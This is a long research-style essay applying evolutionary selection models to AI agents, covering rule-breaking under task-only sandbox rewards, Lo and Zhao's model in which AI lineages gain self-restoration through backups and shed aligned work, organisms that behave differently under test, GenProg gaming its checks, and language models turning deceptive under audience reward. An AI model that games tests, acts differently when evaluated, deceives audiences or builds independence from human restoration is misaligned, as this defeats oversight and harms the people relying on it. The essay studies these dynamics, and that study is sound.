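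The exact match between 80 per cent of rounds and 80 per cent of agents depends on strong assumptions, which Brennan and colleagues relax in an appendix. If the rewarded action is the same for all agents in only half the rounds, and varies independently between agents in the rest, the best share for the task rises to 88 per cent. If it always varies independently, the best share is 100 per cent.

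Milder penalties have a similar effect. If agents that wrongly choose the task keep 10 per cent of their copies instead of none, the best share is 89 per cent. If they keep 20 per cent or more, the lineage grows fastest by ignoring the rule altogether.

### Later training that rewards only the task

Agents that have learned to obey a rule may later train in a *sandbox*, a test environment where an automatic scorer rewards only completed tasks. Brennan and colleagues study this with a learner that keeps count of which action earned a reward in each situation. In the simplest version, it chooses the task with probability

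(times the task earned a reward + 1) ÷ (times the situation arose + 2)

The same average behaviour can arise without any learning. If a population starts with many lineages whose fixed probabilities of choosing the task are spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection changes the lineages' shares so that the population's average probability follows this formula.

Suppose a situation has arisen 100 times and people have rewarded the learner for obeying the rule each time. The learner now breaks the rule with probability 1/102. After *n* further occasions in the sandbox, the probability is (1 + *n*) ÷ (102 + *n*). This reaches one half when *n* is 100, so undoing the habit takes as many occasions as forming it did.

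Violations appear much sooner. The table assumes that an evaluator inspects one randomly chosen copy on each occasion.

| Earlier occasions that rewarded the rule | Sandbox occasions until half the copies break it | Sandbox occasions until the evaluator has probably seen a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

With a hundred times more experience, the first observed violation takes only about nine times as long to appear. This is because the probability of a violation rises roughly in proportion to the number of sandbox occasions, so the expected total number of violations rises roughly with the square of that number. For a well-established habit, inspecting 100 copies on each occasion instead of one reveals a violation in about a tenth of the time.

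The habit resists change because the learner remembers everything. Brennan and colleagues also consider a learner that moves its probability a tenth of the way towards each new result. Seven sandbox occasions are enough to reverse this learner's habit, however long it spent learning to obey the rule.

### Rules that experience cannot change

A designer could make an action unavailable, so that no later training can bring it back. Brennan and colleagues compare such a prohibition with learning in a situation where people never reward the task. An evaluator who inspects one copy on each of 139 occasions would see an average of 4.5 violations by the simple counting learner. If the learner starts as though it had already seen the rule rewarded 10,000 times, the average falls to 0.014, and with a prohibition it is zero.

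Even very rare violations matter if a single one shuts down a whole deployment. With 100 copies, the learner with the strong starting assumption gets through 139 occasions without a violation only 25 per cent of the time.

A prohibition is dangerous when the designer is mistaken. If people actually reward the task on 5 per cent of occasions, and agents that obey the rule on those occasions leave no copies, the lineage dies out on the first rewarded occasion, which is the 20th on average. A deployment of 100 copies that starts with the strong assumption does hardly better. It has about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving 139 occasions, compared with 92 per cent for the simple counting learner.

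Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should build in a prohibition where they are sure people never reward the action, and otherwise let the agent learn. Designers have less need to choose between the two if agents that refuse a rewarded task keep some of their copies. If they keep half, and rule-breakers keep none, a lineage grows fastest by always obeying the rule, as long as people reward the task no more than half the time. A learner can then obey the rule strictly and still change its behaviour if the evidence changes.

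### Tests with small neural networks

Brennan and colleagues trained several small networks in a simulated environment with 144 situations to see whether they behave like the counting learner. In 60 of these situations, people never rewarded the task. Some networks learned to predict which action would earn a reward, and others used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Within each group, some trained only on the newest observation and others also replayed their whole history.

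The predicting network with full replay chose each action about as often as people rewarded that action. Full replay also limited the sandbox's effect. Where people had always upheld a rule, the network broke it 12 per cent of the time after about 21 sandbox occasions per situation, compared with 13 per cent for the counting learner. Predicting networks without replay broke such rules more than 97 per cent of the time after only three or four occasions.

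In each situation, the REINFORCE networks moved towards always taking the action that earned a reward more often, as expected of a method that maximises average reward per attempt. With full replay, they continued to obey the strict rules in the sandbox. But when the task's value rose to twice the highest level in training, they broke those rules 69 per cent of the time with replay and 83 per cent without it, even though they had not yet been in the sandbox.

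These figures are averages over five runs with networks far smaller than a language model. The underlying model also assumes that the learner correctly observes which action earned the reward and cannot influence the evaluator. Brennan and colleagues begin their paper with an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026, in which about 700 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. They say such incidents do not show that selection of this kind produced the agents' behaviour. They propose training an open-weight language model first on human judgments and then on task completion alone, with and without replay, and measuring how quickly it starts to break the rules.

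## Behaviours that cost the agent and benefit others

A costly behaviour can persist if its delayed benefit returns to the same agent or its copies, but many precautions mostly help others. Suppose the coding agents all build on one shared code library, so that every fault an agent catches saves the others time. Checking still lowers an agent's fitness by 0.05, while every agent gains 0.5*x*, where *x* is the share of agents that check. If all of them check, each has a fitness of 1.45, and if none do, each has a fitness of 1.

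### Why a shared benefit does not help

Checking adds ten times as much fitness to the population as it takes from the agent that checks, but it still disappears. When a share *x* of agents check, they have a fitness of 0.95 + 0.5*x* and the rest have 1 + 0.5*x*. The benefit raises both figures equally, so the gap of 0.05 remains. That gap is 5 per cent of the other agents' fitness when almost nobody checks and 3.3 per cent when almost everybody does, so the benefit slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If checking instead raised everyone's output by the same *proportion*, the benefit would not slow the decline.

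*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes the general case, in which cooperators give up some fitness to help others and defectors do not. If all agents are equally likely to interact with each other, defectors always have higher fitness and cooperators disappear, even though a population of only cooperators would have the highest average fitness. Fisher's theorem does not apply, because an agent's fitness depends on how many others cooperate. Among the coding agents, average fitness falls from nearly 1.45 to 1, so an engineer who follows the average score would notice the loss, unlike in the two-type model.

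Engineers face the same difficulty when they train autonomous agents to work together. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that agents responding to individual rewards have little incentive to cooperate.

### Two groups

The agents now form two groups of 100, each with its own library. In group A, 80 agents check, and in group B, 20 do. Each agent gains 0.5 times the share of its own group that checks.

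| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that check | 80% | 20% |
| Benefit to every member | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Fitness with the check | 1.35 | 1.05 |
| Fitness without it | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Copies that check | 108 | 21 |
| Copies that do not | 28 | 88 |
| Share in the next round | 79.4% | 19.3% |

The share of copies that check falls within both groups but rises overall from 50 to 52.7 per cent (129 of 245), because the group with more checkers grows faster and makes up more of the next round. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes the same pattern in a model of competing strains. In the Price equation, with groups in place of agents, the difference in growth adds 3.3 percentage points and the decline within groups subtracts about 0.7.

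The rise depends on group A keeping its extra copies. If the process cut each group back to 100 agents, the two groups would count equally and the overall share would fall to 49.3 per cent.

Even if group A keeps its copies, the rise is temporary. If the same two groups continue, the overall share of agents that check peaks at about 68 per cent in round 12. By then, 94 per cent of all agents belong to group A, so its faster growth can add little more to the overall share, while checking continues to decline inside the group. After about 36 rounds, the overall share drops back below 50 per cent, then falls towards zero.

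In *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity*, Becker, Wienand and colleagues (2018) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* in 96 small wells with very little available iron. One strain released a molecule that makes iron available to every cell in the well, and grew 3 to 10 per cent more slowly as a result. The other strain released none. Wells with more producers started growing sooner, and the producers' overall share rose from about 33 to 50 per cent. It then dropped to about 20 per cent and settled between 20 and 30. In the model they fitted to these data, the producers' share falls inside every mixed well, and wells with few producers eventually reach the same number of cells as the others because all wells have the same capacity.

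The gain lasts only if new groups keep forming with different shares of checkers. Nowak describes a model in which groups split when they reach a certain size and each new group displaces an old one. Cooperative groups grow faster and so split more often, which can outweigh the advantage defectors have within each group.

Groups can also re-form because the population shrinks. In the simulations of *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, free-riders spread, the shared benefit falls and the population declines. The groups then vary more in composition, and some consist only of cooperators. These groups grow larger and revive the population, and then free-riders spread again. Becker and colleagues could not test repeated regrouping in their wells, because too many cells would have died before the producers had released enough of the molecule.

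### Hamilton's rule

In the two-group example, the average checking agent belongs to a group in which 68 per cent check. For the average agent that does not check, the figure is 32 per cent. The difference, 0.36, measures how far the benefit goes to those who pay for it. Multiplied by the full benefit of 0.5, it gives checkers an average advantage of 0.18, which exceeds their cost of 0.05. In general, the behaviour becomes more common overall when

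*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is this difference, *b* is the benefit and *c* is the cost. This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, who derived it for relatives. In his version, *r* is genetic relatedness, which is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. A gene that makes its bearer help a brother at some cost can spread because the brother may carry the same gene.

The rule also explains why the peak comes in round 12. As group A takes over, *r* falls from 0.36 and first drops below 0.1 in that round. At 0.1, the advantage of 0.5 × 0.1 equals the cost.

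Suppose instead that the process pools the agents after every round and draws new groups at random. An agent still belongs to its own group, so *r* is 1 divided by the group size. Checking spreads if the groups have fewer than ten members and declines if they have more. If each group consisted of copies of one agent, *r* would be 1, and selection would preserve any behaviour whose benefit to the group exceeds its cost.

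Kinship is only one source of a positive *r*. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the most general form of the rule covers any cause that brings benefits preferentially to bearers of the trait. Researchers disagree about how much this form explains. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) reports opinions ranging from the view that the rule almost never holds to the view that it is as general as natural selection itself.

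Part of the dispute concerns benefits that are not additive. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, note that Hamilton's original derivation assumed additive costs and benefits, as the two-group example does. If the shared library worked only when nearly every agent checked, a single value of *b* would not describe the benefit. *Evolutionary Biology*, a commentary on van Veelen's work, gives a version of the rule for benefits with a quadratic part. This version needs a second benefit and a second measure of relatedness.

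### Reciprocity and enforcement

Agents can also return a benefit to those who provided it. Suppose the agents work in pairs, and a check by one gives its partner a benefit of 0.5. An agent that follows tit-for-tat checks at first and afterwards does whatever its partner did last time. If *w* is the probability that the same pair works together again, they meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. Two tit-for-tat agents each earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total, while an agent that never checks earns *b* once and nothing after that. Reciprocity therefore pays if

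*w* > *c* ÷ *b*

which is 0.1 here.

Mistakes weaken tit-for-tat. If a server fault makes a check fail, the partner may treat it as a skipped check and retaliate, which starts a long series of retaliations. Nowak describes a more generous version that still checks with probability 1 − *c*/*b* (0.9 in this example) after its partner has skipped a check. Another rule, which he calls win-stay, lose-shift, repeats the previous move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Once most agents cooperate, this rule maintains cooperation better than tit-for-tat.

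Helping can persist among agents that never meet again if they use reputation to decide whom to help. Nowak's condition for this is *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing whether the other agent has helped before, *c* is the fitness the helper loses and *b* is the fitness the recipient gains. If agents interact only with fixed neighbours in a network, cooperators can survive by forming clusters, provided that *b*/*c* exceeds the average number of neighbours.

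Enforcement works in the other direction, by taking something away from agents that skip the check. If every such agent loses a fraction *π* of its copies, checking spreads when *π* > *c*. Errors raise the required penalty. In a formula from Lo and Zhao, an evaluator that misjudges a fraction *e* of agents of either kind needs a penalty above

*c* ÷ (1 − 2*e* + *ce*)

With a cost of 0.05 and an error rate of 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed 6.2 per cent. Lo and Zhao also show that strong penalties can favour apparent compliance over the real behaviour when evaluation is imperfect.

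Someone has to do the enforcing. If the agents do it themselves and this reduces their own output, enforcing is another costly behaviour with a shared benefit, and it can disappear for the same reason that checking can.

### Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI

Lo and Zhao apply these ideas to AI systems that depend on people to restore them after failures. Each individual in their model is an *instance*, a fixed amount of computing power sufficient to run one copy of a reference model. In each round, which stands for one cycle of training and deployment, an instance takes one of two actions. The *aligned* action uses a fraction *c* of the instance's resources to provide a service to humans, such as maintaining infrastructure. The *self-directed* action uses all of the instance's resources to replicate. A lineage passes on its probability of taking the aligned action, which in a large lineage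 is also the share of instances that take it. "Aligned" describes what an instance does, whatever its internal goals.

With probability *p*, a *shock* such as a failure of shared weights hits every instance in the round. A lineage can then partly restore itself, which gives each instance *h*ₐ copies. Humans can also restore an instance, which adds *h* copies. In a normal round, a self-directed instance leaves *m* copies, and humans can add a reward worth a fraction *B* of *m*. In both kinds of round, humans help an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Lo and Zhao call *s* the targeting accuracy, which ranges from 0.5, where humans help both kinds of instance equally often, to 1.

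| | Average copies after a shock | Average copies in a normal round |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | *sh* + *h*ₐ | *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) |
| Self-directed | (1 − *s*)*h* + *h*ₐ | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) |

The difference between the two probabilities of receiving help, *r* = 2*s* − 1, takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

Because shocks are shared, the lineage with the highest geometric mean growth eventually dominates. Lo and Zhao's first theorem gives its aligned share:

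1. If *s* = 0.5, the share is zero. Aligned instances pay a cost and receive no more help than the others.
2. If *s* > 0.5 and *rB* ≥ *c*, every instance is aligned. The extra reward covers the cost in normal rounds, and aligned instances also do better after a shock.
3. If *s* > 0.5 and *rB* < *c*, the share is

*p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) ÷ (*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) ÷ *r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*) ÷ *r*

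with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 as 1.

The first part of the formula, which Lo and Zhao call the hedge, is the value of alignment as insurance. It increases when shocks are more frequent or alignment is less of a disadvantage. The second part, leakage, accounts for humans mistakenly restoring self-directed instances. The third, substitution, accounts for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

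In the simplest case, targeting is perfect, humans give no rewards and lineages cannot restore themselves. A lineage with aligned share *f* grows by a factor of *fh* in a shock and *m*(1 − *cf*) in a normal round. Its average logarithmic growth is highest when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), so the best aligned share is *f* = *p*/*c*. If shocks occur in 2 per cent of rounds (*p* = 0.02) and the cost *c* is 0.10, this share is 20 per cent. A lineage with no aligned instances would grow faster in normal rounds but die out at the first shock.

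The table keeps *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10 and no self-restoration, and varies the targeting accuracy.

| Targeting accuracy *s* | Aligned share without rewards | Reward *B* that covers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.100 |
| 0.95 | 15% | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0% | none is enough |

Without rewards, the share of aligned instances falls to zero once the evaluator's accuracy drops to about 0.855. An evaluator that sends restoration to the right kind of instance 85 per cent of the time therefore preserves no alignment, because self-directed instances receive too much restoration by mistake.

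Rewards have a much larger effect. At an accuracy of 0.9, a reward of 0.05 raises the aligned share from 8 to 21 per cent, and with a reward of 0.125, selection leads to full alignment. The formula gives 100 per cent at a slightly lower reward, about 0.103, because protection against shocks offsets the rest of the cost.

These mixtures assume that instances in a lineage choose independently. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances take the same action in each round. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the same shock probability and cost, and without rewards, full alignment requires a targeting accuracy of at least 0.994. Below that level, the selected share is zero, even at 0.9, where independent instances would keep 8 per cent.

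### How the advantage can erode

Alignment loses its value as insurance when AI systems can restore themselves. With perfect targeting, the selected share in the example falls to zero once a lineage's own restoration capacity reaches about 20 per cent of what humans provide. With a targeting accuracy of 0.9, it falls to zero at about 6 per cent.

A lineage may acquire the capacity to restore itself by spending resources on it, for instance on backups that it controls. In the model, each unit of resources spent on aligned work yields *r*/*c* units of human restoration capacity after a shock, or 8 at an accuracy of 0.9. If a unit spent on backups yields more than that, selection replaces all aligned work with backups. This change is abrupt, unlike the gradual decline that occurs when self-restoration requires no resources.

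Growth can have the same effect without any investment. Suppose humans can restore only a fixed total amount, which they divide among all instances. If the lineage's own capacity is 10 per cent of the human contribution per instance, the selected share at perfect targeting is 10 per cent. When the number of instances doubles, the human contribution per instance halves, and the selected share falls below 1 per cent. Shocks can reverse this by shrinking the AI population. But Lo and Zhao prove that alignment eventually disappears permanently if AI systems can keep growing on average without human help.

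Targeting, like the coding agents' check, burdens those who do it and benefits others. Humans who target their help have to find out which systems help people, while everyone enjoys the resulting services. Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who target their help and those who help indiscriminately, and let the two types grow at different rates. If both benefit equally from aligned systems, the targeting type declines because it alone has to evaluate them.

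Targeting can persist if the people who do it keep enough of the benefit, but only if enough people already target. In the example without rewards, about 71 per cent of humans would have to target perfectly, with the rest at an accuracy of 0.5, before average accuracy exceeded 0.855. If those who target had an accuracy of only 0.9, the share would have to be 89 per cent. When average accuracy is below 0.855, no alignment survives and nobody gains from targeting.

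This is the least realistic part of the model. Inherited human types change over generations of 25 to 30 years, while a company or government can change its evaluation policy within months. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real responses depend on institutions and collective decisions. Institutions could spread the cost of evaluation over everyone who benefits, for example through taxes or fees, which would remove the disadvantage of those who target.

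Even if some alignment survives, it may be too little for people to do well. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth and self-directed activity lowers it. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence grows without limit, at least half of its activity has to be aligned, so a selected share of 20 per cent would not be enough. However, in the model, AI systems that depend entirely on human restoration cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers collapse as humans decline.

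Nobody has measured the quantities these results depend on. Lo and Zhao therefore drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming no rewards or self-restoration. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9 per cent of the combinations and enough for human survival in 2.4 per cent. With a reward of 0.20, the share with enough alignment for human survival rose to 36.4 per cent. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and do not estimate the probability of either outcome.

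### Paying, measuring and removing variants

Rewarding a costly behaviour lowers its net cost for every agent, including modified copies that appear later, but only while the reward continues. If the company stops rewarding the coding agents for checks, the cost of 0.05 returns and checking starts to decline again. Whether anyone has a reason to keep rewarding the behaviour depends on the market in which the agents work.

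Measuring the behaviour changes who receives a benefit or a penalty, but it affects selection only if the score depends on the measurement. If engineers count checks but leave the score unchanged, the checks will still decline. When the behaviour is rewarded, more accurate measurement lowers the reward needed to cover its cost, which is *c*/(2*s* − 1), where *c* is the cost and *s* is the accuracy. In Lo and Zhao's example, raising the accuracy from 0.6 to 0.75 cuts this reward from 0.50 to 0.20, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 cuts the reward by only 0.025.

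Measurement can also turn a shared benefit into a targeted one. Access to the repaired library, worth 0.5, could not preserve checking when every agent had it. Suppose the company instead grants access according to whether agents appear to check. By Hamilton's rule, *r* then has to exceed 0.1, so measurement accuracy above 0.55 is enough. Even poor measurement would preserve checking because the benefit is so much larger than the cost.

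Removing the agents that skip the check changes which variants are present, but skipping the check remains just as advantageous. Suppose engineers delete every such agent once, and afterwards one copy in a thousand loses the check through modification. These copies outgrow the rest, and after about 77 rounds half the agents no longer check. Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion about temporary restrictions on AI systems. If the remaining conditions do not favour alignment, the least aligned type still present eventually dominates. With a cost of 0.05 and 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value in one human generation.

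In every round, engineers could again delete any copies that skip the check, which amounts to a penalty of 100 per cent and requires accurate measurement each time. A built-in prohibition on skipping the check would stop such copies from arising, as long as later modifications could not undo it.

After a single deletion of the variants that skip the check, a continuing bonus for checked work can keep them rare. If one copy in a thousand still loses the check, a 6 per cent bonus leaves skipping at a disadvantage of only 0.7 per cent, and about 14 per cent of agents eventually skip the check. A 10 per cent bonus reduces that share to about 2 per cent.

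## Experiments in which costly behaviours were lost or kept

The coding-agent example assumes that the check has a cost of 0.05. In an experiment, researchers have to measure the cost and then show that it made the behaviour decline. Few studies do both, and the clearest one is on bacteria.

### Bacteria that lost the use of a sugar

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one strain and began growing them in a medium whose only sugar was glucose. The original cells could also live on ribose, a sugar the medium did not contain. Within 2,000 generations all twelve populations lost this ability. Cells that grew faster on glucose left more descendants, so growth played the role of a reward without anyone scoring the cells.

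Cooper, Schneider and colleagues (2001), in *Mechanisms Causing Rapid and Parallel Losses of Ribose Catabolism in Evolving Populations*, isolated seven mutants that had independently lost the ability to break down ribose and compared each one's fitness with that of the original strain. The mutants were about 1 to 2 per cent fitter, so keeping the ribose genes put a cell at a disadvantage of roughly that much per generation.

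An unnoticed mutation elsewhere could have produced the same difference. Cooper and colleagues therefore restored the genes in two of the mutants, and built another strain by deleting the genes with a different method. All three comparisons confirmed that losing the genes was itself an advantage. These experiments are close to the test Sober describes for separating two traits that always occur together.

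Selection against the ribose genes only partly explains their loss. Mutation also removed them unusually often, about once in 20,000 cell generations. A mobile piece of DNA sits next to the genes. When it inserts a copy of itself among them, the two copies can recombine and delete the DNA between them.

In the population model, only about 10 per cent of cells would have lost the genes after 2,000 generations at that mutation rate if losing them gave no advantage. With an advantage of 1.5 per cent but only a single mutant among a million cells, the loss would take about 930 generations to spread to half the population, and most single mutants would die out by chance long before then. With both the mutation rate and the advantage included, half the cells lose the genes in about 380 generations and 99 per cent in about 690.

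Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, adds linkage as a third cause. Some deletions arose in cells that also carried other beneficial mutations and spread with them. A bacterium copies its whole genome, so linkage works here as it did for the checking agents with the better planning method.

The loss is repeatable. In *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, a large deletion in the same genes spread through an entire population adapting to a glucose medium. But repetition alone is weak evidence that the genes reduced fitness, because a mutation this frequent will turn up in every population whether or not it helps. The main evidence is the measured differences in fitness.

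Other abilities of the same bacteria declined for a different reason. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, which follows Lenski's populations to 50,000 generations, attributes most of the decline to mutations that accumulated in unused genes. Such an ability can decay even if keeping it does not reduce fitness, because selection does not remove the cells that lose it. In the Price equation, this decay belongs to the transmission term. A lineage of AI agents could likewise lose a precaution because its score did not depend on it, and an engineer who saw only the decline could not tell whether this had happened or selection had acted against the precaution.

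### Robots that gave away less about food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied a behaviour whose cost depended on how others reacted to it. They simulated 1,000 robots in 100 groups of ten. Each group moved around an arena with food at one corner and poison at another, and the two looked alike from a distance. A robot gained a point for each unit of time it spent near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see.

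Emitting light carried no direct penalty. But robots that had found the food stayed there, so most of the light came from near the food and attracted the rest of the group. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that lit up at the food risked losing its place.

After each generation, Mitri and colleagues bred the next thousand robots from the 20 per cent with the highest individual scores. They assigned the new robots to groups at random, so a robot's light did not preferentially help its relatives. They ran this for 500 generations in 20 separate populations.

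In a control experiment, every robot had to emit light at random half the time, and the robots became steadily more attracted to blue light. When light emission could evolve, the robots also began by emitting light about half the time everywhere. The information their light gave about the food peaked in generation 16 and then fell steeply. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to emit light near the food than near the poison. By the end, they emitted light about 12 per cent of the time near the food.

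Selection accounts for this decline, since each robot's controller stayed fixed for life, so the robot could not learn. The controller consisted of 33 numerical weights connecting sensors to the tracks and the light, and nothing in it represented the aim of keeping food from others.

Signalling never stopped, however, and 11.2 per cent of robots in the last ten generations still lit up more than half the time near the food. Mitri and colleagues argue that as robots signalled less, the light gave less information and attracted fewer competitors, so signalling did a robot less harm. Eventually selection was too weak to remove the variation that mutation kept producing.

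In the two-type model, the cost *c* is constant, and new variation at rate *m* leaves a remnant of *m* ÷ *c*. Among the robots, *c* shrank as the behaviour declined, which leaves a larger remnant. Mitri and colleagues tested the role of mutation by cutting its rate a hundredfold after generation 250. With a constant cost and enough time, the remnant should have shrunk about a hundredfold, but it fell by only a third, from 12 to 8 per cent. This may be partly because 250 generations were too few for such weak selection to take full effect.

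The direct evidence that signalling became less costly is modest. If the explanation is right, selection against signalling should be stronger when robots are more attracted to the light. The correlation between the strength of selection and the attraction averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

Robots can also evolve to help others even when this lowers their own chance of survival. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes swarms in which robots do this for those with which they share information. The review explains this by kin selection, with shared information taking the place of the genes that animals share. In Hamilton's rule, such helpers have a positive relatedness, *r*, which Mitri and colleagues' robots lacked because they were grouped at random.

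### Digital organisms that stopped replicating under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts an experiment by Charles Ofria that shows what happens when the cost of a behaviour applies in only one situation. Ofria studied self-copying computer programs that mutated at a high rate. Programs that performed certain computational tasks ran their code faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he needed the programs' replication rates to stay constant.

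He therefore paused the system at every mutation and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent in the test, although fast replication remained an advantage outside it.

Replication rates held steady at first and then rose. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and some mutants stopped replicating when they received those inputs. These mutants passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. The variants had arisen at random, and the deletion rule did not remove those whose behaviour happened to depend on the inputs.

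Ofria's first fix was to draw the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing, and such a type can still spread. Suppose that performing the task half the time raises growth by 5 per cent per round. If the test deletes half of these mutants once, the type makes up the loss in about 14 rounds and keeps its growth advantage afterwards.

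The fix that worked was to track replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment and delete any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This measured the behaviour wherever it occurred and left no separate test for the organisms to respond to.

Other cases in the collection resemble the coding agents more closely. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and its fitness function counts the tests each candidate passes. For one faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as in order. In another project, the fitness function limited processor time, and programs evolved that slept forever. In both cases, working code had an advantage only if the tests measured whether it worked.

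In a third experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched files that held the correct answers. One program deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave every program a perfect score. The deletion gave the program responsible no advantage over its competitors, but with all scores equal, there was no longer any selection for working repairs. Changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions eventually led GenProg to produce real repairs.

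Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for such stories and chose the best from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that these things happen but not how often. Ofria's case also comes without figures, but the sequence of failed and successful repairs is good evidence of the cause.

### Language models that compete for an audience

Training usually selects behaviours in language models, as copying does in these populations. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less truthful. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from election candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

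For each item, the model wrote two messages. A third model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people from short descriptions of their personalities, and each person commented on the messages and picked one. The first training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, trained the model to imitate the message that the majority picked and the reasoning it had written before that message. The second, *text feedback*, did the same and also trained the model to predict each person's comments.

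The audience's preference was the reward, and the potentially costly behaviour was keeping to the facts. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, and measured each trained model's success in head-to-head contests against the same model before training. GPT-4o judged whether messages contained misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric or encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

El and Zou report in their ICML 2026 abstract that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so the 6.3 per cent increase in sales means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch in 56.3 per cent of contests.

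The first two pairs combine results from different training runs. In the first pair, the 6.3 comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0 from Llama with text feedback. In the second, the 4.9 comes from Llama with text feedback and the 22.3 from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. The next table uses only the model and method that achieved each gain.

| Task and gain | Model and method | Flagged before training | Flagged after | Relative increase |
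|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, 6.3 points | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Elections, 4.9 points | Llama, text feedback | 5.08% | 6.41% | 26.2% |
| Social media, 7.5 points | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |

The sales result is weak. Even the 14.0 per cent rise is only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more pitches in a thousand. El and Zou ran the judge three times on each model, and in two of those runs it flagged 2.54 per cent of pitches both before and after training, so the whole difference comes from the other run. The social media result for Qwen is much better supported, since the three runs gave 1.56 to 1.76 per cent before training and 4.69 to 4.89 per cent after.

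El and Zou also had people check the judge on 20 messages for each of its five questions. Agreement was good except on unsafe encouragement, where the judge missed four of the ten cases that people identified. These samples are too small to show how often the judge raises a false alarm, which matters when it flags only 1 or 2 per cent of messages.

In one case, training increased both success and accuracy. Llama's engagement on social media rose by 2.8 points with rejection fine-tuning and 2.4 with text feedback, while disinformation fell from 7.78 per cent of posts to 6.64 and 5.53 per cent respectively. Accuracy evidently did not reduce engagement with this audience, or Llama found other ways to please it. By contrast, the success of Qwen's sales pitches changed by only 0.1 and 0.5 points, but misrepresentation rose by 57 and 40 per cent from a base of 0.91 per cent. If false claims had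 spread because they won sales, sales should have risen too.

The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Training again helped the models win contests, and the average gain was somewhat larger. The judge found an increase in harmful content in 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 of 20 with the original audience. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

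Real people preferred the product descriptions written by Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), close to the figure for the simulated audience. This doesn't show that the false claims caused the preference. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the effect.

Rejection fine-tuning is simple enough that we can calculate how much of the change selection could produce. Suppose a fraction *x* of posts contain disinformation and the audience always prefers such a post to an accurate one. A pair contains at least one such post with probability 2*x* − *x*², so the rate of disinformation in the posts kept for training is slightly less than double the original. If Qwen imitated the kept posts exactly, it would produce disinformation in at most 3.3 per cent of its posts, up from 1.66 per cent.

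Qwen reached 3.97 per cent with rejection fine-tuning and 4.79 per cent with text feedback. The rejection fine-tuning figure is an average of judge runs that range from 3.23 to 4.98 per cent, so the true rate may not exceed the limit. The rate with text feedback probably does, but that method also trains the model on the audience's comments. Selection among posts therefore seems to explain only part of the increase.

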